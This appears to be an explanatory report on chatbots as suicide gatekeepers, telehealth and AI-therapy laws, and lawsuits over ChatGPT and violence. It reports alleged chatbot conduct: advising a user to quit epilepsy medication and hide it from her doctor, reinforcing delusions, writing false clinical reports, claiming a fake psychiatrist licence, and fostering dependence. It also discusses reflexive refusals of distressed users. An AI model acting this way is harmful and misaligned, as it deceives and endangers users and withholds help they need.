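Slides by the same team, *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention* (2023), report the effects in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

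| What the researchers measured after a year | Effect of training |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence in acting as a gatekeeper | 1.22 |
| Staff members' rating of their own knowledge | 1.06 |
| Knowledge of warning signs and QPR steps | 0.46 |
| Number of students asked about suicide | 0.23 |
| Other gatekeeper behaviour, such as immediate referral | 0.23 |

Staff felt much better prepared after the training, but most did not change what they did. More than three-quarters never asked a student about suicide during the study. The increase in asking came mainly from staff who had already been asking students about suicide or distress before the training. Having students who already came to them with problems predicted which staff would later refer a student, while gains in knowledge and attitudes did not.

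Wyman's team had proposed two theories of how the training might work. The surveillance theory holds that suicidal students show visible signs, so adults who know the signs will identify more of these students. The engagement theory holds that students hide their distress, so the training helps only adults whom students already talk to. The results fit the engagement theory better. The team's survey of students does too, as only 18% of those who had attempted suicide said they would talk to a school counsellor if overwhelmed, compared with 38% of other students.

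An online course also raises confidence more than skill. Chakouch and colleagues randomly assigned 524 Australian adults to online QPR or a new local course. In the QPR group, average confidence rose from 20.7 to 25.1 out of 30, while scores on a test of how to respond to a suicidal person rose only from 7.8 to 8.1 out of 10. The trial had no untrained group, so some of the gain in test scores may come from taking the test twice. Liu et al. (2025) pooled randomized trials and found moderate gains in knowledge and confidence that tended to fade.

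More demanding training may change what people do. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide*, randomly assigned 84 Chinese schools, with more than 4,000 teachers, to an eight-session program or a waiting list. The sessions included role-play in which teachers took turns as the gatekeeper, the student and an observer. Over the next year, trained teachers identified 2,096 students at risk and referred 20% of them to professional help, while untrained teachers identified 1,335 and referred 12%, or roughly 420 referrals against 160. However, the teachers reported these numbers themselves, and the researchers did not collect data on suicidal behaviour among the students.

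A smaller German study, *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022), found similar results for staff. Trained staff in 12 schools had more conversations with students in need, but students who attended their own workshops did not seek help more often.

Little is known about whether gatekeeper training changes behaviour, according to a review by Spafford, Silverman and Gutierrez (2025), *What is known about suicide prevention gatekeeper training*. Gutierrez also co-wrote the community-helper proposal and is therefore aware of how limited the evidence is.

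Deaths are even harder to study because suicide is rare. One county in Wyman's slides had 60,000 adolescents but never more than about six youth suicides in a year, far too few for a trial to detect a change. The European trial instead measured suicide attempts among more than 11,000 pupils. Its results, published in 2015, showed no significant reduction in new attempts at schools where staff had learned QPR. A program that taught pupils directly about mental health roughly halved new attempts. When WSIPP, Washington State's public policy institute, estimated QPR's effects, it had only one randomized study, also from schools in the European Union.

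The best evidence on deaths comes from the federal Garrett Lee Smith grant program. *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith youth suicide prevention program* (Walrath, Garraza and colleagues, 2015) compared counties that used the grants for gatekeeper training with similar counties that did not. In the following year, the trained counties had 1.33 fewer suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24. Adult suicides and other youth deaths did not differ significantly, which makes it less likely that the trained counties were doing better in general.

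Godoy Garraza, Kuiper and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program*, found that the benefit lasted two years and was larger in rural counties, at 2.4 fewer deaths per 100,000. They found no significant benefit three or more years after the activities stopped. Neither study randomized the counties, and the grants paid for other prevention work alongside the training. SPRC's *The impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* therefore recommends gatekeeper training as one part of a larger local effort. The falls in deaths are evidence for the whole package, but they can't show that a helper who follows the three QPR steps saves lives without the other prevention work.

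### How far a chatbot resembles a gatekeeper

Most of this research is about getting people to act, which isn't the main difficulty for chatbots. A teacher may forget the training or be too nervous to ask about suicide, and most suicidal students will never confide in her anyway. A chatbot doesn't get nervous, and its maker can have it ask every time. Suicidal users also already talk to chatbots, which is a considerable advantage if the engagement theory is right. So neither the disappointing results for teachers nor the encouraging results show whether a chatbot would succeed as a gatekeeper.

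The chatbot lacks most of what the coach used to help Luis. The coach had known him long enough to see that he had changed. He also knew the college's counselling service, could sit beside Luis during the call, and would see him at practice on Thursday. A chatbot with memory might detect a change in what a user writes, and it can look up a local service, but it can't go there with the user and usually can't find out whether they went.

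A gatekeeper's job also ends once the person reaches help, so when Luis is talking to a counsellor, his coach can go back to coaching him. A chatbot remains available at any hour after the referral, whether or not the user has called anyone. Nepal and colleagues point out that gatekeeper training aims to connect a person to help, not to make the gatekeeper their main source of support. In their tests, the chatbots that stopped referring users soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's main support.

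*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study by some of the same researchers as the proposal, notes that people online describe replacing their therapists with AI. Most of the young people in McBain's survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. If a user chose the chatbot to avoid burdening anyone, a kind and patient conversation may make it easier to keep hiding the problem from everyone else.

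The proposal responds that the chatbot should be a bridge to human support and that, for people with no viable alternative, the realistic comparison is with no help at all. This is persuasive for someone awake at 3 a.m. who is afraid of hotlines. The grant program's rural results give it some indirect support, since Walrath's team suggested that gatekeepers may matter more where professional help is scarce. But those gatekeepers were local people who could become part of someone's support. A chatbot is a bridge only if its users go on to contact another person, so an evaluation would need to measure how many do, rather than how often the chatbot offered a phone number.

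### What the lower standard would leave out

The most important requirement of a gatekeeper standard is to ask directly about suicide, which the 988 Lifeline's policy also requires. Gatekeepers ask only when they see warning signs, which suits a general-purpose chatbot better than asking everyone. The two standards differ on what to do after asking.

| | Crisis-line counsellor | Gatekeeper with basic QPR training |
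| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the danger | Full safety assessment after recent suicidal thoughts | Asks about suicide, but does not carry out a full assessment |
| Planning | Works toward a safety plan | Persuades the person to accept help |
| Refusal at imminent risk | Must send help if nothing gentler works | No equivalent written rule |
| After the referral | Must confirm that emergency responders made contact | May check on the person, but has no fixed procedure |
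| Oversight | Supervisor at all hours and a review of every dispatch | None |

Leaving out the full assessment makes sense for a chatbot because even clinicians' assessments are unreliable. The lack of oversight is much harder to justify. We ask little of lay gatekeepers because they are volunteers who may face this situation once in their lives. Any one staff member has a 0.03% chance of identifying a suicidal student, according to Wyman's slides. More than a million ChatGPT users a week may be planning suicide, and OpenAI can afford to employ people to review the chatbot's replies to them.

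QPR training is more extensive for people who regularly meet suicidal people. The basic course in the Wyman trial took an hour and a half, but a separate eight-hour course teaches first responders an initial assessment and more advanced referral skills. By that logic, a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people should be held to the first-responder standard.

The gap matters most when someone has already made an attempt and refuses to call for help. A friend with an hour of training would probably phone 911 and stay until the ambulance came, but a chatbot following the same three steps can't do that.

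## Telehealth rules for therapists and the laws against unlicensed AI therapy

Therapists who see clients by video can't go to the person in an emergency either, so regulators require them to prepare for one in advance. California's rule, section 1815.5 of title 16 of its regulations, covers marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers, professional clinical counsellors and educational psychologists. It first took effect in July 2016, according to the therapists' association CAMFT. The version in force since January 2026 appears in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025).

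### What the telehealth rule requires

| When | What the therapist must do | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of treatment | Obtain informed consent | The client knows what they are agreeing to |
| Start of treatment | Explain the risks and limits of remote treatment | The client can choose to see someone in person |
| Start of treatment | Give the type and number of her licence | The client can check it and knows where to complain |
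| Start of treatment | Try to find contact details for local resources, including emergency services, and record the effort | She can get help to the client quickly |
| Every session | Ask for and record the client's full name and present address | She knows who needs help and where to send it |
| Every session | Assess whether remote care suits the client | She can move someone to safer care if their situation has changed |
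| Every session | Follow health-privacy law | The client can speak freely |

A therapist can send emergency help to a remote client only if she knows the client's address. Suppose a therapist in Los Angeles is talking to Maya, who lives in Fresno. Maya admits that she has already harmed herself, then stops answering. If the therapist dials 911, she reaches a dispatcher in Los Angeles, who has to find the right dispatcher for Maya's area. Calling the emergency service near Maya directly is much faster, so the therapist looked up local contacts at the start of treatment. She also needs to know that Maya is staying at her sister's house in Redding this week, because an ambulance sent to the home address on file would go to the wrong place. She asks where Maya is at the start of every session, before Maya has any reason to withhold the answer.

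The client's location also determines which state's law applies. A therapist needs a California licence to treat anyone who is physically in California. She may treat a client in another state only if that state allows telehealth and she meets its requirements. If a California client drives to Reno for the weekend, her therapist may have to postpone their session. The rule gives each state's licensing board authority over anyone who treats people in that state.

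Remote care otherwise has to meet the same standard as care in an office. The California Board of Psychology's *Standards of Practice for Telehealth Regulation Advisory* describes telepsychology as a mode of delivery rather than a type of service, so the usual standards apply. For example, a psychologist can't excuse a poor suicide assessment on the grounds that it was done by video.

The American Psychological Association's advisory telepsychology guidelines recommend more preparation than California requires. Under the guidelines, psychologists should learn how to reach emergency services, hospitals and referral services near each client, plan for places where these services are missing, and identify a support person in the client's life if there is one.

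The privacy duty comes mainly from HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. HIPAA lets a therapist share what is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat, so it doesn't stop her from calling an ambulance. But neither law generally protects what someone tells ChatGPT. HIPAA applies to health plans, most care providers and the contractors who handle data for them. California extended its own law to mental health apps in 2022, but only to apps marketed as facilitating mental health services.

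### Why the duties don't transfer directly

A therapist takes on all of these duties by accepting a patient, usually after an intake conversation in which she can decide that the person needs a different kind of help. Anyone can start typing to a general-purpose chatbot without an intake, and its maker never formally agrees to treat them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026), quoting CBS News, reports that OpenAI responded to one lawsuit over health advice by saying that ChatGPT is not designed to stand in for a healthcare provider.

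Courts sometimes find that a clinician accepted a patient through her conduct. For example, a doctor who gives a stranger specific advice over the phone may have taken on a patient without signing anything. A chatbot that reviews a user's symptoms every night and adjusts the user's plan is doing something similar, although no court has yet treated a chatbot's maker as having a patient.

Some of California's rule would make little sense for a chatbot, even if a company wanted to follow it. Asking every ChatGPT user for their address at the start of every conversation would mean collecting sensitive data from hundreds of millions of people to help very few. Asking only users who seem to be in danger is more reasonable, but they may refuse, and the address is useless unless someone at the company can act on it. Assessing whether remote care suits a user only makes sense if the company has somewhere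 else to send them and is willing to stop treating them remotely. Disclosure is the easiest duty to carry over. At the start of a conversation about suicide, a chatbot can tell the user that it isn't a clinician and, if true, that it can't send help.

### State laws against AI therapy

Several states have restricted AI therapy through their power to license professions. Pluribus News' *States crack down on AI therapy* counted three such laws in 2025, including bans in Illinois and Nevada. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as the next to act. Whether these laws cover ChatGPT depends mostly on whether they regulate what a company claims about its product or what the product does.

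| Law | What it regulates | Does it cover a general-purpose chatbot? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, 2025 | Offering therapy to the public without a licensed professional | Probably not, unless its maker offers it as therapy |
| Nevada, 2025 | Claiming that AI can provide professional mental health care, or programming it specifically to do so | Only if its maker or its replies make such a claim |
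| Utah, 2025 | Chatbots that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or treat a mental health condition | Usually not |
| California, 2026 | Wording that implies a health care licence | Yes, if its advertising or replies contain such wording |
| Tennessee, 2026 | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | Yes, if it does so |
| Colorado and Maine, 2026 | AI that provides therapy without a licensed professional | Unclear if it is not marketed as therapy |
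| Rhode Island, 2026 | Providing or advertising therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Probably not, unless its maker offers it as therapy |
| Vermont, 2026 | Offering mental health services that no mental health professional provides | Arguable |
| New York, proposed | Substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give | Yes |

Much of the later legislation was modeled on Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and similar support, but not to make therapeutic decisions or to communicate with clients therapeutically. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, which is broad enough to describe many conversations with ChatGPT. However, it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and a maker of a general-purpose chatbot would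 presumably rely on that exemption.

The 2026 laws in Colorado and Maine place the same limits on therapists, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). In Maine, offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice. Colorado requires a licensed human to provide all psychotherapy (Digital Health Insights, 2026), and Manatt Health adds that the state has barred insurers from paying for psychotherapy by an AI system. The Rhode Island General Assembly (2026) says its law ensures that licensed professionals always make therapeutic decisions. Manatt Health dates that law from June 2026, while Becker's Behavioral Health dates it from January 2027.

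Nevada bans advertising AI as capable of professional mental health care and letting a chatbot or avatar provide it, according to Mondaq's *Tennessee joins states regulating use of AI in mental health*. But the second ban applies only to systems specifically programmed to provide such care, which leaves out most general assistants. Tennessee's law is narrower still and carries penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Manatt Health found similar bans on posing as a mental health provider in new laws from Colorado, Georgia and Idaho.

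Utah permits mental health chatbots that make the proper disclosures, an approach that MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* contrasts with the bans in other states. Utah also restricts how suppliers use what people tell these chatbots, including for targeted advertising.

Vermont's law is the hardest to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), therapeutic communication can include "reassurance or empathy in response to emotional or psychological distress", which ChatGPT routinely offers. But the interaction counts only if it is "intended" to diagnose or treat a mental health concern, support recovery or give clinical advice, and the act doesn't specify whose intention matters. OpenAI would argue that it intended to build a general assistant.

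The definition of mental health services also refers to therapeutic communications and to therapeutic decisions, which are final determinations about diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that tells a user to stop taking an antidepressant has arguably made a therapeutic decision, while one that comforts someone after a breakup has not. Private parties can sue under the act, so a court may have to decide which responses count as therapeutic decisions. Vermont also counts peer support workers and some unlicensed psychotherapists as mental health professionals, which suggests that its legislature cared more about having a responsible human than about the licence.

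New York's bill would go furthest. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, describe it as barring chatbots from discussions suited to licensed professionals. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, even if users were told they were talking to a machine. The bill would clearly cover general-purpose chatbots, however their makers described them.

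States can also use licensing laws that predate chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI's companion chatbots, under its Medical Practice Act. The state alleges that one of the chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. Manatt Health points out that the state is seeking a court order without having to prove that any patient was harmed. That makes the case much easier to bring than a negligence suit, but most users' conversations would contain much less clear evidence than a false licence number.

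### Medical-device status

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also considers the maker's intent. Software can be a device if it is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the FDA judges this largely from the maker's claims. An app sold as a treatment for depression is therefore likely to be a device, while an assistant sold for general use generally isn't, even if many depressed people use it.

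In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health "to support, not replace, medical care". Wording like this helps keep a product outside the legal definition of a medical device, though the FDA can also consider how the maker designs and promotes the product.

An FDA advisory committee on digital health, which can only advise, is evaluating whether generative AI tools for mental health are devices that need review before sale, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026). When the committee met on this in November 2025, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for a mental health condition. Authorization would also matter under Vermont law, which lets professionals prescribe or recommend FDA-authorized software as part of care that they review. That provision would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses on their own.

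### The epilepsy suit

The clearest test of whether a general-purpose chatbot can practise a profession without a licence is a lawsuit involving epilepsy medication. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Seattle resident, died in February 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on October 27, alleging that ChatGPT had effectively practised medicine without a licence.

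Wan had learned that Amazon was eliminating her job, and she worried that her anti-seizure drug was affecting her speech in interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking it, advised her to hide this from her doctor, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). She sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

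The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The parents allege that stopping the drug contributed, but no court has ruled on this. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

In a similar suit, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) relies on section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which bans practising medicine without a licence. Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, nearly died of blood clots in his lungs in July 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT had diagnosed him with a nervous-system disorder, told him to rest in a recliner and reassured him about symptoms that needed urgent care.

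In California, a defendant that violates a protective statute is presumed careless if the violation caused the injury, and it must then show that it took due care. If this theory works, Winters would not have to establish what a careful chatbot company does.

But a missing licence doesn't by itself cause an injury. In 1926, New York's highest court held that an unlicensed chiropractor's patient, who had become paralyzed, still had to prove poor care, because a licence would not have protected her from an unlucky result. It also held that anyone who offers treatment must meet the professional standard of those who may lawfully give it. New York later changed the rule on licences by statute, and the decision doesn't bind California courts, but its reasoning is persuasive. On this view, the licensing theory would help Wan's parents mainly by letting them compare ChatGPT with a competent neurologist.

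That comparison could hurt OpenAI. The drug's label describes a staged withdrawal, so experts may disagree about the schedule. A neurologist would also have asked whether Wan should stop at all, considered another drug and watched for seizures. No competent neurologist would have told her to hide the change from her doctor.

OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT supplied information, as a medical textbook does, and that the Constitution protects its speech. In a 1985 Supreme Court case about investment newsletters, Justice Byron White suggested that a person practises a profession when they take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgment about that client's own circumstances. Under that test, an explanation of how anti-seizure drugs work would be information, while a schedule for one woman, adjusted around her job interviews, looks much more like practice.

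California also lets unlicensed practitioners offer some kinds of health care if they disclose that they have no licence and avoid certain acts. One of these acts, quoted by Winters's lawyers, is recommending that someone stop taking a drug a licensed practitioner prescribed. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT did almost exactly this, so a disclaimer probably wouldn't bring it within the exemption.

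Winters's lawyers also rely on section 4999.9, California's newer ban on AI that implies it has a health care licence. This argument is weaker because the section took effect almost six months after his emergency, and sounding confident is very different from claiming to be a doctor. The alleged plan for Wan began about two weeks after the section took effect, but her parents would still need evidence that ChatGPT implied it was licensed or that a licensed person was advising her.

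Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes an earlier suit that also alleges unlicensed practice of medicine, and the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* covers one about legal advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers the suit closest to crisis support, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on his mental health treatment.

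The theory will be harder to apply to an ordinary conversation about suicide than to a medication plan. Friends, clergy and volunteers may lawfully ask about suicide and listen to the answer, and a chatbot that does only that does not seem to be practising a licensed profession.

### Accountability and competence against access

Licensing makes a particular person accountable. A California therapist who ignores the telehealth rule commits unprofessional conduct, and her board can discipline her even if the client is not harmed. OpenAI has no licence that a board could revoke, and it can usually face damages or a court order only after someone has been hurt and has spent years in litigation.

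Licensing is also supposed to guarantee competence, and the evidence on chatbots' medical advice is mixed. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomized study by the Oxford Internet Institute, with more than 1,200 participants, in which people using chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than people using a search engine. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full clinical details, the chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases. The users had left out symptoms, and the chatbots hadn't asked enough questions. A chatbot could therefore pass a written licensing exam and still not help users choose the right course of action.

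Miers and Yeh argue against clinical rules for general-purpose chatbots. They note that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help. Some fear stigma or intervention without their consent, and pilots can lose their medical certification over treatment. Miers and Yeh expect companies facing liability to direct anyone who mentions distress to 988, or to end the conversation. Winters's request for relief supports their prediction. He is asking the court to order fixed refusals to diagnose or treat and automatic termination of conversations in health emergencies, which could include conversations with suicidal users.

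Their evidence that chatbots help is weaker. They cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. Replika is a companion chatbot, and users' own accounts can't establish what would have happened without it. If access were lost, people already in clinical care would lose a supplement to treatment, but someone with no therapist might lose the only help they were willing to use.

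Most of the laws already in force probably wouldn't cause that loss, because they let general-purpose chatbots discuss distress. The objection applies much better to New York's bill. A different problem with the existing laws is that they restrict the companies most willing to describe their products as mental health care. Woebot's founder attributed the closure of its app in 2025 largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. If a state bans a purpose-built program that clinicians helped to design, some of the program's users will probably turn to ChatGPT, which the state still allows as long as its maker doesn't call it therapy.

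A state could instead license the AI system. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created a board of autonomous medical practice, with different levels of licence depending on how independently the system worked. A provisional licence would have let companies operate under state supervision for two years, subject to safety tests. Both legislatures adjourned for the year without passing the bills, according to Manatt Health.

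Utah already relaxes its rules for individual companies, and in 2026 it made agreements with one that renews prescriptions and another that offers AI psychiatry. In April the state's medical licensing board called for the prescription pilot to stop immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it before the launch. Agreements like these suit companies that want to provide health care, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has little reason to apply for one while its chatbot can have the same conversations without a licence.

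## Tarasoff, Tumbler Ridge and the duty to protect others

California's telehealth rule is meant to protect the client, but a therapist may also have to take reasonable steps to protect someone her client seriously threatens, even if she has never met that person. Lawyers call this the duty to protect. Since a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, they have been arguing about whether chatbot companies have the same duty.

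### Tarasoff v. Regents

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. The director of psychiatry then ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes and stop trying to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

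Her parents gave this account when they sued. The therapists replied that they owed Tarasoff no duty of care, and a trial court dismissed the suit. The Supreme Court of California revived it in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, notifying the police, or taking some other step. Moore had notified the police, but the therapists knew that Poddar was free again. The parents could therefore sue over the failure to warn, and the case later settled.

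The decision depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Because the therapists had taken Poddar on as a patient, they had to take reasonable care to protect Tarasoff, whom he had threatened, even though they had no relationship with her. The court compared them to doctors who must warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar, so they owed Tarasoff no duty, even though they had detained him and knew about the danger.

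The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that a therapist only has to show the skill of a competent colleague, and that a wrong prediction isn't negligence. It accepted that some warnings would prove unnecessary and called this "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save.

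### How states changed the duty

Some courts then extended the duty much further. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* describes a Delaware case in which a psychiatrist was held liable for a fatal car accident that his patient caused five and a half months after leaving the hospital. Mental health professionals lobbied for statutes with clearer limits, and 37 states had passed such statutes by 2006.

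California's 1985 statute makes a therapist liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. This limit removed most of the risk of liability for failing to foresee violence that nobody had threatened. A therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), Drexel University law professor Anat Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty, 17 that let therapists disclose a threat but don't require it, and four with no rule. An older review, *The Tarasoff Rule*, listed six states without guidance.

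Suppose Daniel tells his therapist that he is going to hurt his former business partner. She asks how serious he is, whether he has a plan and a weapon, and whether he has been violent before. She calls an experienced colleague. If Daniel calms down and agrees to give his gun to his brother, more frequent sessions may be enough. If he doesn't, she warns the partner, calls the police, and may try to have Daniel hospitalised. She writes down what he said, what she did and why.

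| Step | What a therapist can do | What a chatbot company can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess | Ask follow-up questions and draw on what she knows of the client | Have the chatbot ask, or have staff read what the user has already written |
| Consult | Call a colleague or a lawyer | Employ mental health and threat-assessment experts |
| Reduce the danger | See the client more often, involve relatives | Keep talking, restrict the account or close it |
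| Warn the victim | Phone them | Usually very little, because it may not know who they are |
| Notify the police | Call the local force | Refer the user, if it can identify them |
| Hospitalise | Start an involuntary hold if the client meets the legal criteria | Nothing directly |
| Document | Keep clinical notes | Keep the conversation and the reviewers' reasons |

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

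In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the later lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided the case fell below their threshold for a credible and imminent threat, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

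Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March (Fortune, 2026). On April 29, families of people killed or injured filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI was negligent in not calling the police, and that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective because OpenAI had built it to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts instead of challenging them (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026).

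People who were at the school that day, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more suits on September 2. Their new allegation, Bond reports, is that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police but the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called this false. He said that the investigators report to him and that the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had no part in the decision.

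British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit later that month (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

So far, OpenAI has mainly argued in court that the cases belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health care. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If OpenAI wins these motions, the cases won't settle whether *Tarasoff* applies to chatbot companies in California, and a Canadian court could treat *Tarasoff*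 as persuasive authority at most.

The gap of about eight months between the flag and the shooting helps OpenAI, because it makes it hard to argue that an attack was imminent in June 2025. But the *Tarasoff* duty depends on whether the danger is serious, not whether it is imminent, and Poddar killed Tarasoff about two months after his threat. California's statute doesn't mention imminence either. OpenAI had therefore set itself a looser obligation than the one California places on therapists. It is unclear whether a therapist who heard what Van Rootselaar wrote would have had to act, because the conversations aren't public and the California duty requires an identifiable victim.

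Closing Van Rootselaar's account was also a poor substitute for protecting anyone, because it left OpenAI unable to see whether she was becoming more dangerous. A therapist who has learned of a serious threat still has a duty to protect others after cancelling the client's next appointment.

The families also have to prove that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. In *Tarasoff* the police did receive a report, but they let Poddar go.

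### What OpenAI changed

Six months before the shooting, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it "may" refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had begun to loosen its referral criteria several months earlier (O'Leary, 2026). A case can now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a means or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag an account.

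By April, OpenAI's wording was firmer. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. A smaller number of cases go to investigators, who use structured criteria and can consult mental health experts. That month, Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police.

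Solomon also said that OpenAI would review old flags under the new standard. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not confirm this when BetaKit asked.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but it gives no figure for how often OpenAI itself went to the police about violence. Without that number and some record of what the police found, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reports too few people or too many under its new rule.

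### Other suits over violence

OpenAI has addressed the duty to warn more directly in a case about Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people in April 2025. The accused man had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. A woman sued OpenAI, which asked a federal court to dismiss her case in September 2026. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known is much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI staff had read the conversations and some wanted to call the police.

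The Soelberg cases concern what the chatbot said more than a missed warning. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. The complaints allege that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. A suit in state court concerns his mother's death, and one in federal court concerns his own. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the federal suit while the state suit went ahead.

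Blocking a user's account is a milder way to protect someone, as a stalking case the same week shows. A woman alleged that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her, produced false clinical reports that he sent to her family and colleagues, and encouraged him to threaten her life. He had recently left a mental health facility. On April 13 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order shows that a court can act quickly when the possible victim knows about the danger and can ask for help, but a temporary order of this kind doesn't establish that OpenAI owed her a duty of care.

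Her complaint also alleges that an automated system flagged and deactivated the man's account in August 2025, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. OpenAI says it suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation in April, but the woman says it had ignored an earlier report from her. If the allegations are true, software flagged the account and people then made the disputed decision, as in Tumbler Ridge, so better detection alone would not have helped in either case.

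### The case for a bounded duty

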